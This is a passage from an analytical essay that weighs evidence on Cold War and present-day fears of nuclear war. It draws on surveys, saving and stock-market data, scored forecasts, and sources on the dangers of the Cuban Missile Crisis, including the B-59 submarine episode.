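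The child psychiatrist Robert Coles doubted that the fear was widespread. After long interviews with young people, he concluded that deep concern was largely confined to upper-class children whose parents were active in the anti-nuclear movement, and suggested that some were pretending. Beardslee replies that Coles did not explain how he had chosen the children or how many he had interviewed. Bachman's surveys also count against Coles's claim about class, since students who did not plan to go to college were more pessimistic than those who did. Coles also objected that young people carried on as usual whatever they told researchers, and the surveys do not rule this out. By 1986 no study had shown that the nuclear threat caused serious psychiatric harm, and there was little evidence about its effect on behaviour.

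Students who worried about nuclear war did not always despair. Powell describes an analysis by Greg Diamond and Bachman which found that students who often worried about nuclear war were no more likely than others to believe that humanity was doomed. The worriers took more interest in politics than other students, while those who despaired took less. In California, the most worried students also scored better on self-esteem and were more hopeful that people could prevent a war. Press reports of the time tended not to separate worry from despair. In 1983 Newsweek quoted a Houston teacher who said that 95 percent of the freshmen at a presentation on the history of war doubted they would live to 40. The setting alone makes that figure useless as an estimate for American teenagers.

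Surveys that ask about "your lifetime" also make the young look more fearful than their parents. If a teenager with 60 years to live and a parent with 25 both think the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent a year, the teenager should put the lifetime chance at about 45 percent and the parent at about 22 percent. In a 1984 Gallup survey of 514 American teenagers, 51 percent called a nuclear war in their lifetimes somewhat likely and 15 percent very likely. Comparing those answers with adults' answers to the same question would exaggerate any difference between the generations. Young people may still have been more distressed than adults, and many Swedish teenagers thought so. In a survey of 917, only 17 percent believed that adults were very worried about nuclear war.

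### Evidence from outside the United States

Young people in other countries often seemed at least as worried as Americans. Tytti Solantaus and colleagues surveyed 6,851 Finns aged 12 to 18 as part of a study of health habits, which made the researchers' interest in war less obvious. Asked for their three main fears, 81 percent included war. In the Swedish survey, which adapted the Californian list, nuclear war was the top worry, yet only 26 percent thought it would definitely or probably happen in their lifetimes. In Britain in 1983, 52 percent of a representative sample of 15- to 18-year-olds thought nuclear war extremely or quite likely in their lifetimes. Peace Magazine's *Dealing With Nuclear Anxieties In Children* reports a 1985 West German study of 3,499 people aged 9 to 18, in which about half expected their country to be in a nuclear war within 15 or 20 years.

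Eric Chivian and colleagues, working with Soviet doctors, gave a similar list to children at two Soviet summer camps in 1983. Of the 293 who completed it, almost 90 percent found the prospect of nuclear war disturbing or very disturbing, and it was their greatest worry. But they were more confident than American children that nuclear war would not happen in their lifetimes, and 75 percent thought people could prevent one, compared with 25 percent of the Americans.

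Some of this confidence may have come from their schooling, since virtually all the Soviet children had taken part in official peace education. One camp was for children with outstanding records, and the other was for the children of airport workers. The results are therefore weak evidence about Soviet children in general and even weaker evidence about Soviet adults. They do show that one group can worry more about nuclear war than another and still expect it less.

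### Saving as a sign of belief

Because people may exaggerate or hide their fears in an interview, economists have looked at what people did with their money for signs of what they believed. Slemrod (1982), in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, tested whether Americans as a whole saved less when nuclear war seemed more likely. He added a measure of the perceived threat of nuclear war at the time to a standard equation that predicts private saving. If the equation then predicts saving better, and saving falls when the threat rises, the fear of war may be part of the reason.

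Every version of the test showed a large and statistically significant effect, but Slemrod did not regard the results as conclusive. The data covered only the American economy over a few decades, during which the nuclear threat rose and fell only a few times. Inflation, taxes and pensions changed over the same years, and any of them could produce a similar pattern if the equation did not fully allow for it. The threat is also difficult to measure. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986), the published version, used several measures, including the Doomsday Clock, which represents the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' judgment of how close the world is to catastrophe. The clock reflects the opinion of a small group of experts, which households may not have shared.

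The later study of individuals, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, avoids some of these problems because everyone in it faced the same economy. The link between expecting nuclear war and saving less also appeared in people's saving plans. It remained after the researchers allowed for demographic, economic and psychological differences, which makes general gloominess a less convincing explanation. People who had failed to save may still have found reasons afterwards to think the future doubtful.

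Paul Raschky and Liang Choon Wang found that fertility rose nine months after the Cuban missile crisis in states closer to Cuba, which they attribute to people living for the moment. The increase in Florida was nearly 0.2 children per thousand women, or about one extra birth for every 5,000 women. Even if the crisis caused the increase, the change is too small to suggest that many people thought they were about to die.

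### Share prices in October 1962

The stock market seems to offer a better test, since investors had money at stake every day of the crisis. *The Cuban missile crisis never happened* (2014), a post on the blog The Market Monetarist, points out that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was roughly flat over the thirteen days. It argues that shares should have fallen sharply if the world had really been on the brink of nuclear war, so the history books may be wrong.

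Shares did fall at first. According to Time, the Dow Jones average lost 10.54 points on 23 October, the day after Kennedy's speech. This was its biggest drop in four months, though it was just under 2 percent. Prices also fell in London, Frankfurt, Tokyo and Johannesburg, while gold reached its highest price of the year in London.

Burdekin and Siklos (2022), in *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, examined daily share prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico, collecting the Canadian and Mexican figures by hand from old newspapers. American shares fell further on some days in May and June 1962 than on 23 October, during the Cuban missile crisis, and Mexican shares rose that day. In one model, which allows for calm and turbulent days clustering together, American returns were about 0.4 percentage points a day lower during the crisis. A simpler model found no significant effect of the thirteen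 days in any of the three countries.

Burdekin and Siklos put more weight on the worst trading days, when rising uncertainty went with much larger losses in all three markets. This is weaker evidence about the crisis than it sounds, because the American figures cover 559 trading days between 1962 and 1965. The worst 1 percent is therefore only five or six days, and some of those may be unrelated to Cuba. The American result was also only marginally significant.

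The small market reaction doesn't show that investors thought the danger was small. Suppose a share is worth $100 in peacetime, and investors come to see a 10 percent chance of a war that would make it worthless. If cash would keep its value in that war, the share should fall to about $90. If cash would be worthless too, owners gain nothing by selling, and the price can stay at $100. Burdekin and Siklos similarly point out that investors who bet on a crash would probably not live to collect if a full nuclear war caused it. They add that the market was already low and that tension over Cuba was not new. Early in the Second World War, share indices in France and Poland fell by less than 25 percent from their previous peaks, although both countries faced losing their independence.

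The flat prices are strongest as evidence against the idea that investors expected a limited war, one that would have damaged companies but left money worth having. They are much weaker evidence about the chance of annihilation. The fall on 23 October is not reassuring either, even taken at face value. If a war would make shares worthless but not cash, a fall of nearly 2 percent corresponds to a chance of war of nearly 2 percent, which is high for one crisis. Econlib (2017) argues on similar grounds that small market reactions should not comfort anyone, because the world can take only so many small risks of this kind before one ends in disaster.

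### One question from 1982 to 2025

The best way to compare generations is to use a question that pollsters have repeated in nearly the same words, such as how likely Americans think their country is to get into a nuclear war within the next ten years. The first three readings below come from Moore's *Nuclear Tests By India And Pakistan Have Little Effect On Public Opinion*, and the fourth comes from YouGov.

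| Date | Likely | Unlikely | Neither answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 1982 | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| Around 1990 | 28% | 69% | 3% |
| June 1998 | 37% | 61% | 2% |
| October–November 2025 | 46% | 37% | 17% |

On this measure, Americans in 2025 expected nuclear war about as much as they had in one of the tensest years of the Cold War. The two polls are not perfectly comparable. YouGov surveyed 1,148 members of an online panel, while Gallup's 1998 poll used telephone interviews with a random sample, and people find it easier to say they are not sure on a screen than to an interviewer. Excluding everyone who gave neither answer, the share saying "likely" is 52 percent in 1982 and 55 percent in 2025. The difference is too small to mean much, but these figures do not readily suggest a steady decline from Cold War fear.

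Protest is also an unreliable measure of fear. In June 1982 about a million people marched to Central Park in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. Nothing on that scale accompanied YouGov's 2025 poll, yet 65 percent of respondents said they were very or somewhat concerned about personally experiencing a nuclear war. Fifty-seven percent of Democrats thought such a war likely within ten years, compared with 37 percent of Republicans. Some of those answers may have reflected opinions of President Donald Trump as much as of the weapons, since 88 percent of Democrats lacked confidence in his decisions about them.

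### Age, birth cohort and period

Two generations can give different answers for three reasons. An age effect comes from being young or old, whatever the year. A cohort effect comes from having been born at a particular time, and people carry it through life. A period effect comes from events that influence everyone at once. The three are hard to separate because a person's age is the current year minus the year of birth. Comparing 20-year-olds in 1982 with 20-year-olds in 2025 keeps age constant but changes both the cohort and the period.

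Answers to the ten-year question suggest that period matters more than cohort or youth, even though "each generation fears its own catastrophe" sounds like a claim about one of those two. The share of Americans expecting nuclear war fell from 48 percent in 1982 to 28 percent around 1990, but fewer than one in five adults at the end of that time had been too young for the first poll. If none of these newcomers had expected nuclear war and everyone else had answered as before, the share would have fallen only to about 39 percent, so many people must have changed their minds. Bachman's surveys also suggest that period matters more. Frequent worry quadrupled between the classes of 1976 and 1982, but all the students were in their last year of high school, and being born six years later could hardly explain such a large increase.

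A single survey can't separate the effect of age from the effect of generation. In YouGov's poll, 42 percent of people aged 45 and over said they had considered what they would do in a nuclear attack, compared with 31 percent of younger adults. The difference could come from growing up during the Cold War, or from older people having had more years in which to think about it. To find out, pollsters would have to ask the younger group again when they are over 45.

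## Scoring the old fears against what happened

The nuclear war that people feared never came. This counts heavily against anyone who was nearly certain of war, but only slightly against anyone who gave it one chance in three.

We can compare two forecasts by how likely each one made what actually happened. A forecaster who gave war a 2 percent chance gave peace 98 percent, and one who gave war 33 percent gave peace 67 percent. Peace therefore favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 98/67, or about 1.5. Someone who found the two forecasters equally believable beforehand should now favour the first by about 59 to 41, so peace is weak evidence against the second.

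| Stated chance of war | Chance left for peace | Factor by which it loses to the 2% forecast | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 98% | 1 | 0.0004 |
| 33% | 67% | 1.5 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 10% | 9.8 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 1% | 98 | 0.98 |

The Brier score is a common measure of a forecast's error. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

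If war had come, the 33 percent forecast would have beaten the 2 percent forecast by a factor of more than 16, and we would have learned much more about the two forecasters than we did from peace. More forecasts also help. If the more worried forecaster had given 33 percent to each of ten unrelated disasters, the other had given each 2 percent, and none had happened, the less worried forecaster would have come out ahead by a factor of about 45.

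Arguments about old warnings often depend on this difference. In *Wasn't Attlee wrong?*, an online discussion of a warning by Clement Attlee, Britain's prime minister after the Second World War, one contributor accepts that the close calls of the Cold War suggest a significant chance of disaster. The contributor still counts Attlee's prediction as wrong because he had said disaster was nearly certain.

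Some forecasts cover periods that have not ended, so only part of each can be scored so far. The average answer in the Pittsburgh survey was a one-third chance of nuclear war in the respondent's lifetime. Suppose someone aged 25 in 1982 gave that answer, expected to live to 80 and thought the risk was the same every year. By 2026, 44 of the forecast's 55 years had passed, and it implied about a 28 percent chance of war during them.

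### Predictions with dates

The strongest public predictions are easier to test. Mueller collects many of them in *Atomic Obsession*, including one from 1960 by C. P. Snow, the British novelist and scientist. Snow called it a "certainty" that a nuclear bomb would go off "within, at the most, ten years" if the arms race between the superpowers continued and accelerated. In a later essay, Mueller (2018) repeats the prediction without the condition. People often drop such conditions when they repeat a prediction, so the conditions are worth recording alongside the deadline.

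| Forecaster | Prediction | Condition | Deadline | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bertrand Russell, philosopher, 1951 | The end of human life, a return to barbarism, or a single world government | "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs" | End of the century | None of these |
| Herman Kahn, nuclear strategist, about 1960 | "we are not going to reach the year 2000" without a cataclysm | Unless people gave strategy "more serious and sober thought" | 2000, "maybe" 1965 | No cataclysm |
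| C. P. Snow, 1960 | A nuclear bomb will go off | If the arms race continues and accelerates | 1970 | None outside tests |
| John F. Kennedy, 1960 | There might be "ten, fifteen, twenty" nuclear-armed countries | None | 1964 | Five |
| A scientist quoted by the writer John McPhee, 1974 | A deadly nuclear explosion "once every four or five years" | None | None | No such explosion by 2026 |
| Hans Morgenthau, political scientist, 1979 | The world is moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war | None | None | No nuclear war by 2026 |

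Snow's prediction failed, even though the arms race did continue and each superpower eventually had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. If "certainty" meant 99 percent, a 2 percent forecast would have given the actual outcome about 98 times as much probability as Snow's did. Snow may have used the word for emphasis, as people do when they want governments to act, but his forecast still has to be scored as he stated it.

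The scientist's prediction did even worse because it gave a rate. If deadly explosions happened at random about once every five years, the chance of none in the 52 years from 1974 to 2026 would be about 1 in 33,000.

Rival states kept their weapons and did not use them on each other, an outcome missing from Russell's list. This outcome was not "quite unforeseeable". *Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey, 2023) quotes the economist Jacob Viner, who suggested in November 1945 that the prospect of nuclear strikes "may make statesmen and people determined to avoid war". In 1955 Winston Churchill predicted that safety would be "the sturdy child of terror".

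Kahn's prediction is nearly impossible to score because his condition for avoiding a cataclysm may have been met. Strategists, including Kahn, thought seriously and at length about nuclear war after 1960. Morgenthau set no deadline, but the rivalry behind his prediction ended about ten years later. Kennedy said only that there "might" be ten or more nuclear powers, which is compatible with almost any number.

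Mueller, like Miron, picked only failed warnings, but some forecasters underestimated the danger. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, told the Senate in 1945 that the Soviet Union, working in complete secrecy, would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb, and more likely 20. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, in 1949.

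### Nuclear alarm as a habit

In *How Dangerous?*, the historian Gavin (2020) argues that American alarm about nuclear weapons has outlasted each of the dangers that prompted it. As early as 1947, people considered a nuclear third world war all but inevitable, but it never happened. When that fear eased, they expected dozens of smaller states to get the bomb, and later they expected terrorists to get it. Neither happened, although some leading experts had thought a terrorist nuclear explosion on American soil was nearly certain.

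Gavin compares recent fears of "rogue" states with the case of China under Mao Zedong. China had fought American troops in Korea and attacked India, and Mao talked about winning a nuclear war. After testing a bomb in 1964, China built few weapons, remained deterred and soon became a de facto American ally.

Gavin sees a rational motive for the alarm. Even a weak state with a few nuclear weapons can deter the United States from intervening against it, so American leaders have a strong interest in stopping the spread of the bomb, however likely nuclear war is. If Gavin is right, an official warning about a new nuclear state is weaker evidence of danger than it seems, because officials would have reason to give it even if the danger were small.

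Mueller measures public attention by counting articles on nuclear topics in an index of American magazines. There were more than 400 a year from 1961 to 1963, about 120 in 1967, an average of 71 a year from 1972 to 1978, and 665 in 1983. Mueller thinks the fear rose and fell with political tension. It did not track the number of weapons, since the American and Soviet arsenals both became more destructive while the count was low.

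Mueller points out that France could easily devastate Germany, yet the two countries live comfortably side by side. If intentions matter more than arsenals, people had good reason to worry more about nuclear war when relations between the superpowers were bad.

Habitual alarm is a poor guide to danger, but it also doesn't show that the danger was small. Gavin accepts that the costly policies of the Cold War may have prevented a catastrophe, and adds that declassified documents show its crises were "far more unstable and dangerous than we had thought". In *Article Review 1*, Mueller (2010) criticises an earlier article by Gavin for still taking the Cold War's dangers too seriously, arguing that the Soviet Union had no plans for the kind of direct aggression that nuclear weapons might deter. The two agree that the alarming forecasts failed but disagree about how dangerous the period was.

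### Expert forecasts scored decades later

Public warnings seldom include probabilities, and the people who give them are often trying to change policy, so private forecasts are a better test. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. The forecasters were anonymous, so they had little reason to exaggerate.

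Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other actors would test a nuclear weapon and officially declare having one within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The researchers compared specialists in each subject with well-educated forecasters from other fields. They also scored a simple formula that gave every case the actual base rate over the following years. The formula had an unfair advantage, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known those rates.

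| Subject and range | Base rate | Specialists' Brier score | Other forecasters' Brier score | Formula's Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New nuclear powers, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| New nuclear powers, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Border changes, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Border changes, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
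| Border changes, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Everyone became less accurate at longer ranges, but specialists on nuclear weapons still did well at 25 years. They gave an average chance of 72 percent in the cases where a country became a declared nuclear power (India, Pakistan or North Korea) and 9 percent in the other cases. The figures for non-specialists were 52 and 13 percent. Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes, where errors grew about two and a half times as fast as in the nuclear forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the causes of building a bomb are better understood than the causes of a state breaking up.

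The results don't support the idea that experts always exaggerate. When specialists on nuclear weapons put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-specialists. Both groups underestimated how much borders would change.

This is encouraging for long-range forecasting, but the evidence is limited. The researchers chose things that change slowly, and the period was fairly calm. The samples were small, and forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. They also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so someone who thought the chance was 3 percent had to enter zero. Zeros made up 65 percent of all answers.

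In 1997 the researchers also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists on nuclear weapons gave an average of 5 percent for the next 10 years and 11 percent for the next 25. The others gave 13 and 18 percent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but only slightly. Over the 25 years, the specialists had given an 89 percent chance of no use and the others had given 82 percent, a ratio of 1.09. All 34 people were forecasting the same event, so their forecasts count as only one test.

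If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the ranking would have reversed, with average Brier scores of 0.85 for the specialists and 0.73 for the others. Forecasters who thought deterrence was fragile scored worse than those who thought it was robust, but this proves little for the same reason. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the true risk in those years could have been 5 percent a year or a billion times smaller. The two groups' forecasts for the risk over 100 years were almost the same, at 40 and 42 percent, and that period ends in 2097.

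### When a warning changes the outcome

A warning can also fail to come true because people acted on it. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of war at 40 percent if governments do nothing and 10 percent if they act. They act, and there is no war. It would be unfair to score the forecaster on the 40 percent, so the 10 percent forecast is the one that counts. It gave peace a 90 percent chance, and a forecast of a 2 percent chance of war would have given peace 98 percent, which is only 1.09 times as high. But a forecaster who never said what action would help, or by how much, can claim credit for any peaceful outcome.

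Fear led to some safeguards. During the missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and in June 1963 their governments agreed to a direct teletype link, the hotline. The treaty of August 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, had a longer history. *Experiment in Annihilation* describes the American hydrogen bomb test of March 1954, which yielded about fourteen megatons instead of the expected four to six. The explosion also gave the public its first real look at a secret programme. *Out of the Nuclear Shadow* (2015) recalls how the chemist Linus Pauling then spent years getting scientists around the world to sign petitions and joining protests against the bomb.

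By 1961, the case for a ban on nuclear testing included preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. *Scorpions in a Bottle* (1961), a report in *Engineering and Science* on arms-control seminars at the California Institute of Technology, warned that the weapons would spread faster without controls on testing, and that more nuclear powers would mean more danger of accidental war. It is hard to show that the 1963 test ban treaty prevented a war. Mueller notes that the agreements signed after the missile crisis did not reduce either side's arsenal. China did not sign the treaty and exploded its first bomb in 1964.

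That explosion set off the best-documented case of alarm changing policy. Until then, Gavin writes, most American officials regretted the spread of nuclear weapons but thought they could do little about it. Some, including Secretary of State Dean Rusk, suggested giving the bomb to friendly countries such as India and Japan. After the Chinese test, President Lyndon Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defense secretary, to study the problem. It recommended using every policy short of preventive attack to stop further spread. Johnson pushed the new policy through, and it laid the groundwork for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

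Kennedy's fear of ten or twenty nuclear powers may not have come true partly because governments shared it. Mueller argues more simply that most countries never wanted weapons that are expensive, hard to build and likely to provoke their neighbours. Comparing countries would help to decide between the two explanations. In the 1970s the United States put heavy pressure on South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan, and only Pakistan went on to build a bomb. Sweden, Brazil and Argentina also abandoned nuclear programmes. If countries under little pressure gave up as often as similar countries under heavy pressure, that would suggest the fear did little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

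The best evidence about whether the Soviet Union intended to start a war comes from the Warsaw Pact's archives. Mueller cites the historian Vojtech Mastny, who studied them and found that all the alliance's war plans assumed an attack by NATO. Mastny concluded that nuclear deterrence was irrelevant to preventing a war the Soviet Union did not want to start. If he is right, the fear of a deliberate Soviet invasion was largely a false alarm, and American nuclear weapons did not prevent an invasion.

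We can learn much less from these records about inadvertent war. According to the 1961 seminar report, nuclear war was more likely to begin by accident, or because one side feared an attack by the other, than with an attack out of the blue. Fear could therefore cause a war as well as prevent one, so the report favoured second-strike forces, such as missiles in submarines, which gave leaders less reason to fire in a hurry. Avey argues that fear of losing control also discourages nuclear-armed states from fighting each other at all. If that is true, fear was one of the safeguards, and the danger would grow if a later generation stopped worrying.

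To tell whether people averted an inadvertent war or imagined the danger, investigators need to know what happened when things went wrong. A false warning that a duty officer caught, or an unauthorised launch that a lock on a warhead stopped, would show that the danger was real and that the precaution worked. If decades of complete records contained no such incidents, there was probably little danger to guard against.

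## Working out how dangerous October 1962 was

Historians know more about what went wrong in the Cuban Missile Crisis than in most Cold War scares. They also know the odds that several of the people in charge put on disaster, which ranged from about zero to 50%.

### The participants' own odds

| Participant | Estimate | Of what | When stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John F. Kennedy, president | Between one in three and even | War | After the crisis, in a book of 1965 |
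| Robert McNamara, defense secretary | One in 50, later much higher | Nuclear war | 1987, then the 1990s |
| McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser | One in 100 | Nuclear exchange | In retrospect |
| Douglas Dillon, treasury secretary | About zero | Nuclear war | 1987 |
| Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Low, with no figure | Nuclear war | In retrospect |

Kennedy's figure comes from Theodore Sorensen's 1965 biography, which quotes Kennedy as putting the chances of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". Writers often turn this into the odds of nuclear war. *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016) introduces it as the chance of war with the Soviet Union and in the next sentence treats it as the risk of a nuclear exchange. But a war over Cuba could have begun, and perhaps ended, without the use of nuclear weapons. Sorensen was also a loyal aide, and high odds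 made Kennedy's success look more impressive.

Some evidence suggests that Kennedy took the danger seriously. He told the families of White House staff to leave Washington or stay near a telephone, according to a course handout by the engineer Martin Hellman, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Stanford University). Hellman found this in a book by Fedor Burlatsky, who had been an adviser to Khrushchev and so is not an ideal source on White House orders.

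The best source for three of the others is Nye (2012), in *The Cuban missile crisis at 50*. Nye, a political scientist, was one of the scholars who met Kennedy's surviving advisers at Harvard in 1987. McNamara told them that during the crisis he had thought the chance of nuclear war might be one in 50. He put it much higher after learning in the 1990s that the Soviet Union had already delivered nuclear weapons to Cuba. In a book published in 1986, McNamara also recalled leaving the White House one evening and fearing that he "might never live to see another Saturday night". The handout lists this among the participants' views of the odds, but McNamara could have felt that fear even if he thought the chance of nuclear war within days was only one in 50.

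In 1987 Dillon said that "we didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange"; "about zero" is Nye's paraphrase. Dillon also said that military action had begun to look increasingly necessary, and admitted that not everyone had detailed information about what would have followed. So Dillon, like Kennedy, thought fighting was a real possibility, but they differed over what would come after it. Nye's short description seems to be the only source for Taylor's view. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* quotes Bundy's estimate of one in 100.

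### Why people in the same room disagreed

A leader could have chosen to start a nuclear war, or one could have begun inadvertently. Anyone who thought mainly about deliberate war had reason to feel confident that it would not happen, because Khrushchev was badly outgunned and would have been choosing to destroy his own country. According to Nye, Dillon could not see how the situation could have escalated to nuclear war.

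Kennedy and McNamara worried more about losing control. Kornbluh (2012) quotes Kennedy's tapes of the early discussions of an air strike, in which McNamara said he did not know "what kind of a world we live in after we've struck Cuba" and asked how the two sides would stop at that point. Someone with this worry can expect a disaster even while believing that both leaders are sane.

Even the worried advisers seem to have overlooked much of the danger. Bernstein finds that nobody in the ExComm dwelt on the chance of a catastrophic error, such as an officer on either side launching a missile by mistake or in anger. The group generally assumed that organisations would carry out their orders correctly. If so, McNamara's estimate of one in 50 mostly covered the risk that political and military moves would escalate, and included little for accidents.

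The estimates also affected the danger. Dillon thought nuclear war almost impossible, so he was willing to push the Soviets harder. Taylor thought the United States had let them off too easily and should have removed Castro. Robert Kennedy later wrote that if six of the ExComm's members had been president, "the world might have been blown up", a line the political scientist Graham Allison quotes in the Christian Science Monitor's *Fifty years after Cuban missile crisis* (2012). A low estimate from someone who wanted to invade is not very reassuring, since the president might have acted on it.

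### Nuclear weapons that Washington did not know about

The plan for attacking Cuba called for 500 bombing sorties, followed by an invasion with 90,000 soldiers. The CIA believed there were about 8,000 Soviet troops and technicians on the island. There were actually about 42,000, and they had tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons for use against troops and ships. Allison puts the number of these weapons at about 100.

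American officials learned of these weapons only in 1992. McNamara then said that an invasion force "almost surely would have been met by nuclear fire", and that this would have required a nuclear response. His claim depends on whether Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, could use the weapons without asking Moscow, which historians dispute.

Nye writes that Soviet forces in Cuba had authority to use nuclear weapons against an invasion. The historian Sergey Radchenko, in Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, concludes that their commander, Pliyev, probably did not. The argument that he did relies on a draft order of 8 September, which Moscow never sent. The order needed two signatures, and according to Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, historians who used Soviet records, the chief of staff signed it but the defence minister did not. On 22 October,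 the day of Kennedy's speech, the Kremlin explicitly prohibited Soviet forces from using any nuclear weapon in Cuba. But in a 2024 interview, Meduza's *Closer now than ever*, Radchenko said Khrushchev withdrew Pliyev's authority that day, which implies that Pliyev had some until then. The essay is more careful than the interview, but it does not settle whether Pliyev had authority.

Locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon were not yet widespread, so Pliyev and some more junior officers could almost certainly have fired theirs without permission. They might also have refused to fire them. According to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*, the Soviet officer in charge of the nuclear weapons in Cuba later wrote that "only madmen could unleash a war" with tactical weapons. But Cuba was not invaded during the crisis, so his remark may not show what he would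 have done under attack.

The date of an attack would have mattered too. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured an air strike, and a speech was drafted to announce that one had taken place. If Kennedy had ordered it before 22 October, the attack would have come before Pliyev received the explicit ban. According to Allison's Christian Science Monitor article, Robert Kennedy had no doubt the president would have chosen an air strike and invasion if forced to decide within the first 48 hours.

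Kornbluh, drawing on the journalist Michael Dobbs's book *One Minute to Midnight*, reports that the hidden weapons included dozens of cruise missiles with nuclear warheads. At the height of the crisis, the Soviets moved some of them close to Guantanamo Bay, the American naval base in Cuba, in case of an invasion. On 24 October, Khrushchev had warned a visiting American businessman that if the United States attacked Cuba, the base would "disappear the first day". American planners who heard this could not have known that the threat was literal.

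### Two U-2 flights on 27 October

On 27 October, a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Washington knew this, but did not know that Soviet officers on the island had fired the missile without orders from Khrushchev. Four days earlier, Kennedy and his advisers had agreed that if an anti-aircraft missile brought down a U-2, American planes would attack the site that had fired it. Kennedy decided to wait, which infuriated his military commanders. If he had followed the plan, he would have killed Soviet soldiers to punish Khrushchev for something Khrushchev had not ordered.

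About an hour before the shooting, another U-2 pilot, Captain Chuck Maultsby, got lost on a mission over the Arctic and flew deep into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American F-102 fighters took off from Alaska to escort him home. Because of the alert, the F-102s were carrying air-to-air missiles with nuclear warheads. Hellman quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan, who found that the only remaining control over those warheads was the discipline of individual pilots in single-seat aircraft. The Soviet fighters never reached Maultsby or met the American fighters.

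Maultsby's flight shows that a navigational error could bring nuclear weapons close to a fight, though several more things would have had to go wrong before anyone used one. Soviet officers in Cuba shot Anderson down without asking Moscow. They used a conventional missile, and the ban of 22 October concerned nuclear weapons, so the shooting does not show that they would have fired those too. It does make it harder to assume that everyone would have waited for Khrushchev's approval.

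Bernstein mentions two further errors, both American. The Strategic Air Command sent its DEFCON 2 order over open channels, where the Soviets could hear it and might have taken it as preparation for a first strike. The United States went ahead with a test launch of a long-range missile from California, which Soviet agents could have mistaken for the start of an attack.

### The submarine B-59

B-59 was one of four Soviet diesel submarines that left the Kola Peninsula for Cuba on 1 October. Each carried one nuclear torpedo, but the American navy did not know this. On 27 October American ships found B-59 and dropped practice depth charges as a signal to surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of the signal, but only after the crisis had started, and Hellman suspects it never reached the crews.

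Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was aboard B-59. In a 1997 talk, published in English as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he recalled temperatures of about 50°C, carbon dioxide at several times the normal level, and sailors fainting. The submarine crews could not communicate reliably with Moscow and pieced together the news from American radio stations.

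The surviving testimony is less clear-cut than the popular story, in which three officers voted on whether to fire the torpedo, two were in favour, and Arkhipov saved the world by voting no. Krepon (2010) retells the story this way but warns that oral histories are only as reliable as the memories of the people telling them.

| Source | Position | Account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vadim Orlov, radio intercept officer | On board, but not on the conning tower | While submerged, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. He then calmed down, consulted two officers and surfaced. |
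| Viktor Mikhailov, navigator, and Anatoly Leonenko, torpedo officer | On board, but not on the conning tower | Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared for firing, then changed his mind and surfaced. |
| Ryurik Ketov, captain of another submarine | Not on board | After surfacing, Savitsky thought the Americans were attacking and ordered a dive and the torpedo made ready. Arkhipov called him back. |
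| Vasily Arkhipov | On the conning tower | American searchlights blinded Savitsky, who could not give any orders until it was clear that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. |
| The submarine commanders' draft report, December 1962 | Written for their superiors in Moscow | No incident on B-59. |

The most quoted line comes from Orlov's version, in which Savitsky shouts that they will blast the Americans and die but sink them all. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser also gives Orlov's less quoted ending, that Savitsky "was able to rein in his wrath". Peace News summarises Mikhailov and Leonenko's version from *Nuclear Folly*, Serhii Plokhy's history of the crisis. In that version, Savitsky had already thought better of firing once by the time the submarine surfaced and an American aircraft flew over, shining a searchlight and firing tracer bullets close by.

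Ketov described what happened next in a 2012 interview with the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington. He said that Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but could not get down the narrow stairway because a signalling officer and his equipment were in the way. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed Savitsky. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. This is the most detailed account of Arkhipov stopping his captain, but Ketov was on a different submarine.

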